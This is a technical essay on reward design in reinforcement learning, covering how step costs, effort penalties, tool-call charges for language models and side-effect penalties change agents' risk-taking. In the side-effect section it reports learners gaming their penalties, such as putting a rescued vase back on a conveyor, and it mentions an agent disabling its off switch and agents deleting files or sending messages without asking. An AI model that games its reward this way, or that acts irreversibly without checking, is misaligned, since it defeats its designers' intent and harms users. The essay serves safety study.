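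Adaptive control, the branch of engineering in which a controller estimates its system while operating it, has a method called cautious control that follows the same logic. In DTU Compute's *Cautious controllers* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the Technical University of Denmark, the control formula includes the factor

b̂² / (b̂² + p)

where b̂ is the current estimate of how strongly the action works and p is the variance of that estimate. This is Brainard's correction again. As the controller becomes more certain, p approaches zero and the caution disappears.

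That may never happen, because a controller that acts gently learns little about how strongly its actions affect the outcome. With b̂ = 1 and a target of 10, raising p from 0.25 to 4 cuts the action from 8 to 2 if nothing else affects the outcome. If the measurement noise stays the same size, the smaller action provides only a sixteenth as much information about the motor's strength. The estimate then stays poor, so the action stays small. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's 1971 research report, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*.

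### People pointing beside a penalty

People face the aiming problem whenever they move quickly, because their hands don't land exactly where they intend. In 2003, Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy tested how well people allow for this. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013) describes the design. Participants had to reach out quickly and touch a screen showing a green circle and a red one, each with a radius of about 9 mm. They gained 100 points for touching green and lost either 100 or 500 for touching red. The centres of the circles were 1, 1.5 or 2 radii apart, so the circles overlapped at the two smaller distances, and a touch in the overlap counted for both.

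The best place to aim is away from the centre of the green circle, on the side opposite the red one. Aiming too close to red incurs frequent penalties, while aiming too far from it often misses green as well. Participants did shift their aim as the penalties and distances changed. Their winnings were between 92.0% and 106.9% of what an optimal choice of aim point would earn on average. (With a limited number of attempts, a lucky participant can exceed the average.)

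*Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, a later experiment, put the penalty circle above, below, to the left or to the right of the target. When people lost points for touching the circle, their average landing point moved away from it by a similar distance in all four positions.

Zhang and colleagues showed that the 2003 task could not establish that people are near-optimal planners who know their own errors well, although these results suggest it. They simulated a participant whose touches followed a Gaussian distribution. The participant knew how widely the touches scattered but wrongly believed that they fell uniformly within a circle. This participant still aimed less than 1 mm from the best point on average and earned 97.0% of the maximum. Expected winnings hardly change with the aim point near the optimum, so a good score doesn't require an accurate model of the noise.

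Zhang and colleagues then tested people's knowledge of their errors more directly. Eighteen people practised touching targets within a time limit. Their errors were larger vertically than horizontally, with a typical ratio of 1.44. Next, they saw pairs of shapes and chose the one that would be easier to hit. Eight of the 18 chose as if only the area of the shape mattered. The other ten took some account of how their touches scattered, but they all underestimated the vertical stretch, and eight of those ten chose as if their errors were the same size in both directions.

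People's aim is measurably off when the reward falls abruptly at a boundary. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, Ota, Shinya and colleagues (2019) had 21 people make fast reaching movements towards a line 30 cm away. Stopping closer to the line earned more points, up to 100, but going past it earned none. This task is almost exactly the aiming problem. If the points rise in a straight line from zero at 7 cm, each centimetre of margin reduces the score by about 4.3 points. For a person with σ = 2 cm, the formula then gives a margin of 3.5 cm and an overshoot on 4.0% of attempts, close to the optimal rate of 3.9% that Ota and colleagues calculated.

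Most participants aimed too close to the line. On the second day, Ota and colleagues showed 11 of them a picture of their last 50 endpoints after each block of attempts, to show them their own scatter. The pictures didn't help, as this group's average distance from the best aim point was 0.39 cm, compared with 0.30 cm for the group without them, a difference well within chance. In an earlier experiment that Ota and colleagues cite, even nine days of practice did not bring people close to the optimum.

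Ota and colleagues also asked participants to place a drawing of an error distribution where it would earn the most. People did better with a uniform distribution than with a Gaussian one. With uniform errors, they only had to line up the edge of the distribution with the boundary, whereas with Gaussian errors they had to weigh a small chance of losing everything against a small gain on every other attempt. Research by Wu, Delgado and Maloney, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, suggests that people might aim too close to the boundary partly because they tend to underestimate small probabilities in movement tasks.

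Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026), in *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, used eye movements to test whether added noise makes people more cautious. Their 120 participants looked quickly at a bar that gave rewards on one half and penalties on the other. Both increased towards the centre, and the penalties were twice as large as the rewards. For the first 300 attempts, participants received accurate feedback about either where they had looked or their score. For the next 300, Wolf and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees of visual angle to the feedback, so that participants' aim seemed less reliable than it was.

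On average, people moved their aim away from the penalty, from 0.84 to 0.93 degrees from the centre. The best aim point moved about three times as far, by 0.24 to 0.28 degrees. Their real scores, calculated from where they had actually looked, still improved in the noisy half. Many had been aiming too close to the penalty, and the false errors moved their aim towards the distance that suited their real errors.

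## Why a cost on every step makes the learner hurry

A safe route is usually longer than a dangerous one, so raising the step cost c tends to bring the learner back towards the hazard. In the corridor with p = 0.01 and L = 100, the edge route costs 10c + 10 to first order, and the detour costs 12c. At c = 1, the edge route costs 20 and the detour costs 12, so the learner takes the detour. At c = 10, the edge route costs 110 and the detour costs 120, so the learner takes the edge route.

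If the short route has n exposed steps and the safe route takes m extra steps, the safe route is better when

pL / c > m / n

In the corridor, m/n is 0.2. The ratio pL/c is 1 when c = 1 and 0.1 when c = 10. The two routes cost the same at c = 5, where both ratios are 0.2.

Only the ratio of the hazard penalty to the step cost matters, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the policy. For example, raising the hazard penalty from 100 to 1,000 and the step cost from 1 to 10 gives the same policy. Adding the same number to every reward can change the policy, because it changes the step cost relative to the hazard penalty.

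*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends checking a reward function's indifference points, where a risky option and a safe one score equally, and comparing the implied risk tolerance with what people would accept. With a step cost of c, the learner will accept an extra chance of falling of up to about c/L to save one step, which is 1% at c = 1 and 10% at c = 10. Few designers would choose 10% on purpose, but they could easily do so by accident when tuning c to make a robot faster.

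### Ten policies on the 4×3 grid

On the 4×3 grid, ending at −1 instead of +1 lowers the reward by 2, so with a step cost of 0.04 the learner accepts up to 2 percentage points of extra risk per move saved. The detour from the third cell of the bottom row avoids about 2.2 points of risk per extra move, so it is barely worthwhile. The learner takes the shortcut if the step cost exceeds 0.045.

*Making Complex Decisions* includes an exercise to find every step cost at which the optimal policy changes. Without discounting, a fixed policy's expected return plotted against the step cost is a straight line, and the average number of moves determines its slope. Each change in the optimal policy occurs where two of these lines cross. Solving for all the changes gives ten optimal policies, one for positive step rewards and nine for step costs. The last two columns describe runs from the start cell.

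| Step cost | What changes in this range | Runs ending at −1 | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.022 | No risk in any cell | 0% | 7.7 |
| 0.022 to 0.027 | Bottom right corner: aims west, not at the wall | 0% | 7.7 |
| 0.027 to 0.045 | Cell beside the hazard: aims north, not at the wall | 1.4% | 6.7 |
| 0.045 to 0.085 | Third cell of the bottom row: takes the shortcut | 1.4% | 6.7 |
| 0.085 to 0.453 | Second cell of the bottom row: heads for the shortcut | 2.7% | 6.4 |
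| 0.453 to 0.731 | Bottom right corner: heads into the −1 exit | 3.6% | 6.3 |
| 0.731 to 1.564 | Start: goes east, towards the shortcut | 18.9% | 5.9 |
| 1.564 to 1.650 | Third cell of the bottom row: heads for the −1 exit | 79.4% | 5.1 |
| Above 1.650 | Cell beside the hazard: steps into it | 89.0% | 5.0 |

Raising the step cost from 0.1 to 1.7 shortens the average run by less than 1.5 moves but increases the share of runs ending at −1 from 2.7% to 89%. At the highest cost, the learner heads for the nearest exit, even though it is the −1 exit. Gao describes the same pattern in reverse, with better conditions making the policy more conservative.

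Published thresholds vary. In *Making Complex Decisions*, from the textbook's third edition, the learner takes no risks for step rewards between −0.0221 and 0, takes the shortest route to +1 between −0.4278 and −0.0850, and heads for the nearest exit below −1.6284. The calculation behind the table reproduces −0.0221 and −0.0850 but gives −0.4526 instead of −0.4278 and −1.6497 instead of −1.6284. Smith's *Expectimax and Utilities* gives −1.65 for the lowest threshold and −0.03 for the start of the no-risk range. The −0.03 figure is close to the step reward at which the learner's action in the cell beside the hazard changes.

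The editions also differ over whether the final move into an exit carries the step cost. The third edition includes it and Hahsler does not, so the start cell has a value of 0.705 in the third edition and 0.745 in Hahsler. This cannot explain the different thresholds, because every run that ends makes exactly one such move. Without discounting, including the step cost on that move lowers the return of every finishing policy by the same amount.

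### Pushing against a wall for free

The no-risk policy looks broken. In the bottom right corner, the learner aims south into the outer wall. Each move has a one in ten chance of slipping sideways to the west and otherwise leaves the learner in place, so getting out takes ten moves on average. Aiming west gets it out of the corner much sooner, but one time in nine it slips north into the −1 exit before it moves west.

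When the step cost is zero, the learner loses nothing by waiting, so it is right to push. At a step cost of 0.022, the total penalty for the 8.9 extra moves is about 0.20, which equals the expected loss from the one-in-nine chance of a bad exit. In the cell beside the hazard, a slip either way frees the learner, so pushing west takes only five moves on average, and the learner keeps doing it up to a slightly higher step cost.

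If each step earns a reward instead of a penalty, the learner avoids the +1 exit as carefully as the −1 exit, because either would end the rewards. It stays safe but never completes its task. Without discounting, its total reward is infinite, and *Making Complex Decisions* points out that every policy is then optimal as long as the learner's moves in the three cells next to the exits cannot take it into either exit.

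### When the hazard is the quickest way out

A step cost affects the choice of policy because runs can end at different times. If every run lasted exactly 50 steps, a step cost of c would subtract 50c from every policy's total reward and leave their ranking unchanged. When a fall ends the run, it also stops the step costs, so a high enough step cost makes falling attractive to the learner.

The corridor is already close to this point at c = 10. If a fall ends the run, then at c = 11 walking along the edge costs about 115 on average and the detour about 132. Stepping straight off the cliff costs 11 + 100 = 111, so the optimal policy is to jump. Raising L would prevent this. So would returning the learner to the start after a fall, as the standard cliff-walking task does.

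A learner can have the same incentive to hurry even when no one chose a step cost. In adversarial imitation learning, a program learns from an expert's demonstrations, and a second network scores how closely each action resembles the expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that one common score, the logarithm of a probability, is never positive. The learner therefore tends to end the episode as soon as it can, even when the expert was doing a different task.

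*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a direct test for this bias. The learner can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. In one version every reward is +1, so it should stay, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should leave. An algorithm that tends to assign negative rewards everywhere does well on the second version and badly on the first, so testing only on tasks where finishing early is correct would hide the fault.

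Simulated walking tasks often end early when the body loses its balance. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found that early termination adds false optima when the task uses costs instead of positive rewards. In one of these, an inverted pendulum ends the run as soon as possible. The paper suggests penalizing termination or giving an "alive bonus" for every step that does not end the run. The bonus is a negative step cost. It suits balancing, where the designer wants the run to continue, but in a task with a goal it can produce a learner that never finishes.

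### What discounting does to a step cost

With a discount factor γ below 1, a run of T steps that ends at an exit worth X has the return

−c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) + γᵀX = −c/(1 − γ) + γᵀ( X + c/(1 − γ) )

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. A step cost of c therefore has the same effect on the policy as removing the step cost and adding c/(1 − γ) to the value of every exit, including hazards. At γ = 0.9, a step cost of 1 adds 10 to the value of each exit.

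This makes DeNero and Klein's cliff map much easier to understand.

```
 .     .     .     .     .
 .     #     .     .     .
 .     #    +1     #    +10
 S     .     .     .     .
-10   -10   -10   -10   -10
```

The near exit is three moves away along the cliff or seven over the top. The distant exit is five moves away along the cliff or nine over the top. With γ = 0.9 and noise of 0.2, changing the living reward alone produces five different behaviours:

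| Living reward | Adjusted near exit | Adjusted distant exit | Adjusted cliff | Optimal behaviour from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | −10 | Distant exit, over the top |
| −1 | 11 | 20 | 0 | Distant exit, along the cliff |
| −2 | 21 | 30 | 10 | Near exit, along the cliff |
| −5 | 51 | 60 | 40 | Straight off the cliff |
| +2 | −19 | −10 | −30 | Never leaves |

On the adjusted scale, wandering forever is worth zero. A fall is no worse than wandering forever at a living reward of −1, and better at −2. As the step cost rises, the adjusted values of the three kinds of exit become proportionally closer, so the learner's choice depends more on the distance to each exit and less on the exits' original values. At a living reward of +2, every exit is worse than staying. The learner switches between the first four behaviours at living rewards of roughly −0.85, −1.8 and −4.3, and it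 stops leaving above +1.

DeNero and Klein also ask for a policy that goes to the near exit over the top, and no living reward in this sequence produces it. A charge large enough to make the near exit preferable has already made the cliff edge preferable too. The discount can separate the two choices. From the top row directly above the near exit, that exit is two moves away and the distant one four, so without noise the near one is better when γ² > 10γ⁴, or γ < 0.316. (Niekum sets a quiz with the same answer, on a row of cells with 10 at one end and 1 at the other.)

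Settings of γ = 0.3, noise 0.2 and living reward 0 work. The learner avoids the route along the cliff despite the low discount factor, because on that route the cliff is only one slip away. A 10% chance of losing 10 on the next move counts as a loss of 0.3, while the near exit, three moves away, is worth only 0.027. Discounting favours short routes, as a step cost does, but it shrinks distant rewards far more than a danger next to the learner.

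The designer has fewer options on the bridge. DeNero and Klein ask their students to change either the discount or the noise, starting from 0.9 and 0.2, so that the learner tries to cross to the exit worth 10. Reducing the noise below about 0.017 works, but no discount works while the noise stays at 0.2. After the first move east, the learner still has four moves on which it could fall, and it survives all four only 41% of the time. Even with no discounting, continuing across is worth about −55, compared with 1 for the near exit.

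On a bridge without noise, whether the learner should cross depends only on the discount factor γ. Crossing is better only if 10γ⁴ > 1, so a learner with γ = 0.5 turns back even though there is no risk. An observer could easily mistake this impatience for caution.

### Where a step cost does add safety

On the bridge, turning back is both safer and shorter than crossing, so a step cost favors it. Without discounting, the learner starts turning back at a slip probability of 2.1% per move, and a step cost of 1 lowers that threshold to 1.2%. At a slip probability of 1.5%, the step cost therefore makes the learner turn back, with a 1.5% chance of falling, instead of crossing, with a 7.3% chance.

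Hurrying also reduces risk when danger is spread evenly, as it might be for a drone that can fail at any moment in the air. If every step has a cost c and the same chance p of a loss L, a route of N steps has an expected cost of about N(c + pL), so the shortest route is the safest and has the lowest expected cost. A learner that knew the risk would choose this route even without the step cost. The step cost still discourages lingering when the learner has not yet experienced a failure or when the designer has left failure out of the reward.

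The designer can also penalize steps near the hazard more than steps elsewhere. In the corridor, suppose each of the nine edge cells beside the cliff between S and G has an extra penalty h. This adds 9h to the edge route's total penalty, while the detour's extra length adds 2c to its total. With c = 1, the detour is better for any h above about 0.22, even if no move slips. The designer has to know where the danger is to set this penalty. A uniform penalty doesn't require this knowledge, but it gives the learner no reason to prefer one cell to another.

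### Why designers charge for steps anyway

Designers mostly use step costs to get the learner to finish its task. In an undiscounted task with a reward only at the goal, a learner that wanders for an hour before reaching the goal scores as well as one that goes straight there. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to planning problems, fixes this in a typical way, with a reward of −1 on every step until the learner reaches the goal and the episode ends.

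Step costs can also speed up learning. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons for Q-learning in a task without noise. If all estimates start at zero and the only reward is 1 at the goal, the time needed to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with the number of states. If each step has a cost of 1 instead, the number of steps needed grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

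Until it first reaches the goal, a learner with only a goal reward receives only zero rewards, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another. With a step cost, the value of each action it tries falls below zero, so untried actions look better and it explores more systematically. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* analysed one environment in which the step cost also made good and bad actions easier to tell apart. At a discount of 0.95, the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, was about 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the step cost.

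This kind of exploration has a drawback beside a cliff, because stepping off is also an untried action with an estimate of zero. DeNero and Klein warn their students that when every action tried so far has a negative estimate, an untried one may have the highest estimate. A learner that keeps returning to an edge cell will therefore tend to step off it at least once, even if it makes no random moves.

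A constant penalty on every step has worked better on physical robots than its reputation suggested. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained several kinds of robot from camera images, using only a constant negative reward until they reached the goal. The experiments took nearly 200 hours of robot time. The policies could outperform those trained with detailed guiding rewards, even on measures designed for the guiding rewards. The method needs an initial policy that reaches the goal often enough by chance and a tuned time limit for each attempt.

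A designer who wants this speed without the added risk-taking can set the step cost c and the hazard penalty together. If c = 1 and the designer accepts an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of a fall for each step saved, the penalty should be about 10,000. If tuning later raises c to 5, the penalty has to rise to 50,000 to keep the same tolerance.

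## Costs on acting when doing nothing is free

A learner can always avoid the effort cost, k, by waiting instead of acting. Take a single decision between the two. Acting gains g and leads to a hazard state with probability q₁, while waiting leads there with probability q₀. If there is also a step cost c, the expected returns are

acting: g − q₁L − k − c

waiting: −q₀L − c

The step cost appears on both lines and cancels. Acting is better when

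g − (q₁ − q₀)L > k

If waiting is safe, q₀ is zero, and the learner should act when the gain minus the expected harm exceeds k.

The hazard penalty L multiplies the difference in risk between the options, so raising it moves the learner towards the safer one. Raising the action cost k moves the learner towards waiting, even if waiting is more dangerous.

### Which actions an effort cost removes

Suppose waiting is safe and the learner can do either, both or neither of two jobs.

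| Job | Gain | Chance of losing L | Net benefit at L = 100 | Net benefit at L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 5 | 3% | 2 | −1 |

With L = 100 and an effort cost of k = 1.5, the learner stops doing the harmless job but keeps doing the risky one, so it has as many accidents as before and gets less done. Raising k above 2 would stop it from doing the risky job too, but then it would do nothing. With L = 200 and no effort cost, the learner stops doing the risky job and keeps doing the harmless one.

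An effort cost first removes the actions with the smallest net benefit, which are also the riskiest if all the gains are about equal. For example, if three jobs are each worth 5 and carry risks of 0%, 1% and 3%, their net benefits at L = 100 are 5, 4 and 2, so a rising k removes the riskiest job first. A designer who tests k only on jobs like these could wrongly conclude that it makes learners careful in general.

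On a longer task, raising an effort cost can make the learner take more risk before it makes the learner passive. Suppose the goal in the corridor is worth 100, waiting at the start is safe and free, and there is no step cost. The slip probability is p = 0.01, and a fall subtracts 100 from the return without ending the run. To first order, the detour returns 100 − 12k and the edge route returns 90 − 10k. The learner takes the detour when k is below 5, walks along the cliff edge when k is between 5 and 9, and stays at the start when k is above 9. The switch from the detour to the edge happens at the same value as it would with a step cost, because every step on these routes is an action.

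### When waiting is the dangerous choice

Suppose standing still carries a 5% chance of losing 100, and a correction removes this risk but gains nothing else. The correction raises expected reward by 5, so the agent won't make it if the action cost k is above 5.

Some machines, such as balancing robots, have to correct themselves on every step. With k = 6, ten corrections would add up to an effort cost of 60. Standing still for ten steps carries a 40% chance of a loss, or an average loss of 40 if the first loss ends the run. The learner therefore stands still, which may look careful, although a learner without the effort cost would correct itself every time and avoid the loss.

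### The inactivity trap

A learner can also fall into the inactivity trap, becoming passive even though the optimal policy is active. The effort cost applies from the first attempt, but the learner may not find any reward until it has practised for a long time. It may settle on doing nothing before then and never discover that acting yields a higher return.

One example is Continuous Mountain Car, a standard test task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. The learner earns 100 for reaching the top and loses 0.1a² at each step, where a is the strength of the acceleration, a number between −1 and 1. A run ends when the car reaches the top or after 1,000 steps.

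If the car reached the top after 100 steps at full acceleration, it would score 90. A failed run at full acceleration scores −100, and a failed run with uniformly random accelerations scores about −33. A car that accelerates at random therefore has to reach the top on at least a quarter of its runs to average zero, the score for staying put.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) called this reward deceptive in *GEP-PG*. They tested DDPG, an algorithm that adjusts a neural network's actions in whatever direction raises its estimate of the return. Until the car first reaches the top, weaker acceleration has the higher estimated return. With random noise added to its actions, DDPG reached the top within 50,000 steps in only 22% of 1,000 trials. Adding the noise to the network's parameters instead raised this to 42%.

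An exploration method that ignored the reward needed fewer than 4,000 steps on average, and it usually reached the top while its policies were still essentially random. Colas and colleagues concluded that the task is simple for an algorithm that the reward doesn't mislead. But part of the difference may come from how the methods explore, because a random policy can push consistently for a whole run, while action noise keeps changing.

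### Energy charges on robots

Robot designers often add a penalty for energy use or strong movements to the reward, to save the battery and protect the motors. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot that can use propellers to help it climb steps. To climb a step as high as its wheel's radius, the robot needs an upward thrust of about 46% of its weight. Propellers use a lot of power, so an energy penalty heavily penalizes the thrust the robot needs to climb.

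Li and colleagues therefore trained the robot without the charge for 1,900 rounds, by which time it had learned to climb. They then added the charge and trained for another 4,000 rounds. They tried different weights on energy in this second phase, found a trade-off between efficiency and reliability, and chose a weight of 4. In simulation, on a step as high as the wheel's radius, the resulting policy used about 27% less power on average than the best fixed level of thrust. The real robot, running the same policy, climbed two 6 cm steps in 8 of 10 trials.

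The robot also had a reason to stop just short of its goal. It earned reward on every step for staying upright, and reaching the goal ended the run. Li and colleagues compensated for this by adding 9 points to the goal reward for every step left in the run.

The weight on an energy penalty is hard to choose because it has no obvious unit. *ECO* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to walk, criticizes energy penalties for this and treats energy as a constraint instead. The designer sets a limit on energy use, and training optimizes the walking policy within that limit.

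### Charging language models for tool calls

Language models can also learn to use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, before answering a question. Tool calls take time and money, so some designers penalize them during training. The model can avoid the penalty by answering without a tool.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls with each call. In one version of their search experiments, a correct answer after m calls earned

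cos( πm / (2m + 4) )

This is 1 for no calls, 0.87 for one, 0.71 for two and 0.5 for four. A wrong answer earned nothing, however few calls the model made.

Because the charge multiplies the reward, its expected size is smaller when the model is unlikely to be right. Suppose one search raises the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 10%. The expected reward is 0.087 with the search and 0.01 without it. If the designer instead subtracted a fixed 0.13 per call, the same search would have an expected reward of −0.03, so the model would do better to guess. Wang and colleagues tried adding a separate reward for using few calls and found that the model could raise its score by making fewer calls, even if it didn't answer correctly.

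The next table compares this version with the same training without a charge. It covers Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers).

| Model and test | Correct, no charge | Correct, with charge | Calls, no charge | Calls, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, Natural Questions | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| 7 billion, HotpotQA | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.74 | 1.46 |
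| 3 billion, Natural Questions | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3 billion, HotpotQA | 27.9% | 26.0% | 1.72 | 1.03 |

The larger model lost almost no accuracy, but the smaller one lost about five percentage points on Natural Questions. Wang and colleagues also trained a small maths model to run code. With the charge, it made half as many calls on AIME 2024, and its accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, describes this as a 14.2% drop. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the model's score fell from seven correct answers to six.

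### When the calls stop altogether

Wang and colleagues' other version trains on a group of attempts at each question. It gives the highest reward to correct attempts that use no more tool calls than the fewest used in any correct attempt so far. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, rebuilt this method for three sizes of a newer model, Qwen3.5. After 300 training steps, the largest, with 27 billion parameters, had almost stopped using tools, making 0.01 calls per attempt. This did not happen with the two smaller models.

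Ye and colleagues point to two causes. First, the model's own attempts set the standard for a good attempt, so the standard gets stricter as the attempts get shorter. Second, once all the attempts in a group make the same number of calls, the model can no longer learn what a call is worth by comparing them.

Early attempts at using tools can also fail, as early attempts at climbing the hill do. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) examined training runs in which every attempt with tools was wrong on about 40% of the questions where the model tried a tool. The figure for attempts without tools was about 25%.

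The fix in *CARE-PO* is to make doing nothing cost something. Before training, another model estimates how many calls each task needs and lists the evidence that those calls should find. The cost of an attempt is then

(calls + repeated calls) / estimated calls needed + share of the evidence not found

An attempt with no tool calls finds none of the evidence, so it has a cost of 1 even if the answer is right. An attempt that finds all the evidence using exactly the estimated number of calls has the same cost. Ye and colleagues also add a successful example to each group, so that the model always has an attempt with tools for comparison.

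On GAIA, a test of long research tasks, the largest model's success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%, while its average number of calls fell from 10.7 to 5.2. But a judge model rated 21% of the calls that the 9-billion-parameter model no longer made on GAIA as necessary. The same model also lost accuracy on all four shorter question-answering tests, falling from 75.8% to 63.2% on one of them at its most economical setting.

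*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the penalty for extra calls on hard questions. If 14 of 16 attempts at a question fail, extra calls can lower the reward for a correct answer by at most an eighth. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 51.6 on four knowledge tests with 2.08 calls, compared with 46.8 and 2.87 calls under standard training. The number of calls on maths questions hardly changed. The method also changes how the model learns from individual words, so the reduced penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

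*Act Wisely* (2026) rewards economy only among attempts that are already accurate. It reports over 90% fewer tool calls together with higher accuracy.

### Checks before a risky step

In most of these experiments, a tool call only fetches information or runs a calculation. An agent that can delete files or send emails also makes calls to check that a risky step is safe, and a penalty on every call applies to these checks too.

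Suppose deleting an old file is worth 5, but there is a 1% chance that it is the wrong file, which would cost 100. Opening the file first removes this risk. With a charge of k per call, the expected returns are

check, then delete: 5 − 2k

delete without checking: 4 − k

do nothing: 0

When k is below 1, the agent checks before deleting the file. When k is between 1 and 4, it deletes the file without checking, and when k is above 4, it leaves the file alone. Raising k from zero to 1.5 therefore raises the chance of losing the wrong file from zero to 1%.

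No published study appears to have measured whether a penalty on tool calls makes agents skip such checks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) comes close in one respect, by combining a safety score with a penalty. A judge model scores the agent's whole sequence of actions, so it can lower the score for an unsafe step even if the final answer looks fine. However, the penalty is for writing more than 400 tokens (words or parts of words) in a turn and doesn't depend on the number of calls.

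*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) comes closest to measuring the checks themselves. Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office in which every tool is labelled by its effect, such as reading, writing or destroying. An agent should read data before changing it and ask the user before doing anything irreversible. Before training, their model made 94 deletions or sends without asking on one set of test tasks.

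Kovalenko and Redchych then trained small models on examples of safe, economical work. One model's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of tasks. With new tools, the model stayed economical but kept only part of its habit of asking first. An agent's habit of saving calls can therefore generalize better than its caution. The training did not penalize calls, so the results don't show what effect a penalty would have.

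A designer could also use labels like these to protect the checks, by penalizing deleting but not reading. The returns in the file example then become 5 − k with the check and 4 − k without it, so the agent always checks before it deletes.

### Charging for consequences

A common reply to all these problems is that designers should penalize what an action changes rather than the action itself. The hazard penalty already does this for dangers the designer has thought of. Side-effect penalties are meant to cover the dangers the designer missed, such as a robot breaking a vase that no one mentioned in the reward.

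Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure damage by how many situations the learner can no longer bring about. Let R(x; y) be how easily the learner can get from state x to state y. It is the largest average value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is a discount factor. R is 1 if the learner is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The relative reachability penalty compares the learner's actual state s with a baseline state b, such as the state it would be in if it had done nothing:

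d(s; b) = average over all states y of max( R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

The learner loses β times this amount, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If an action puts 10 of 100 equally reachable states permanently out of reach and changes nothing else, d is 0.1.

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability, a side-effect penalty, on a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the learner can still move it. Without the penalty, the learner pushed the box into the corner and scored 0 on a scale where the safe route scores 1. With the penalty, it scored close to 1.

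A simpler penalty, based only on whether the learner could return to the baseline state, scored 0. Pushing the box either way makes an exact return impossible, because the learner ends up on the other side of the box, so the simpler penalty was the same for both routes.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalized the idea from reaching states to earning rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the learner several extra reward functions. The learner doesn't pursue them, but it pays for changing how well it could. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return it could get on the i-th extra reward after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The learner then maximises

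R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The extra rewards can be random. Five random ones were enough to prevent side effects in the small grids, probably because damage such as a box stuck in a corner interferes with many different goals at once.

The penalty can still make the learner passive. In these grids, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the run, which reduces every Qᵢ to zero. Finishing therefore incurs a penalty of λ and is worth 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues found that the learner never reached the goal when λ was above 1. With a low discount factor, even ordinary movement carried a substantial penalty, much like an effort cost.

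*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, using statistical methods with guarantees about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. It also replaces the Q-values with other scores, so the idea can be used beyond small grids. Exact relative reachability is impractical in larger worlds because it requires comparing every pair of states.

The main objection to both penalties is that the baseline can encourage unwanted behavior. If the baseline is the starting state, the learner has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, the learner took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world where the learner never acted, the learner may undo its own good work. In another grid, it earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back on the belt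 to reduce its penalty.

Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoids both problems, but it assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of driving on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the penalty doesn't discourage the driver from spilling it.

Attainable utility preservation has a further problem here because it penalizes gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that a learner would not benefit from disabling its own off switch. But suppose that doing nothing has a probability q₀ of ending the run, and that a correction removes this risk and changes nothing else. The penalty for the correction is then

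λ · q₀ / (1 − q₀)

The penalty is only 0.05λ at q₀ = 5%, but 9λ at 90%. With Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the 9λ penalty is about six times the value of the goal, so the learner won't steer away from the crash unless crashing has a large penalty of its own. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline for the car, such as following the road, but admit that a baseline that works for every task is hard to define.

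## Which learning algorithms take the noise into account

Some standard learning algorithms never learn to keep a margin, even where noise makes one worthwhile, because they leave the noise out of their estimates. Whether this happens depends on which action the program records after each step and what it assumes about the next action.

### Q-learning and SARSA on the cliff walk

The standard example is a cliff walk from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* implements it on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns.

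```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  G
```

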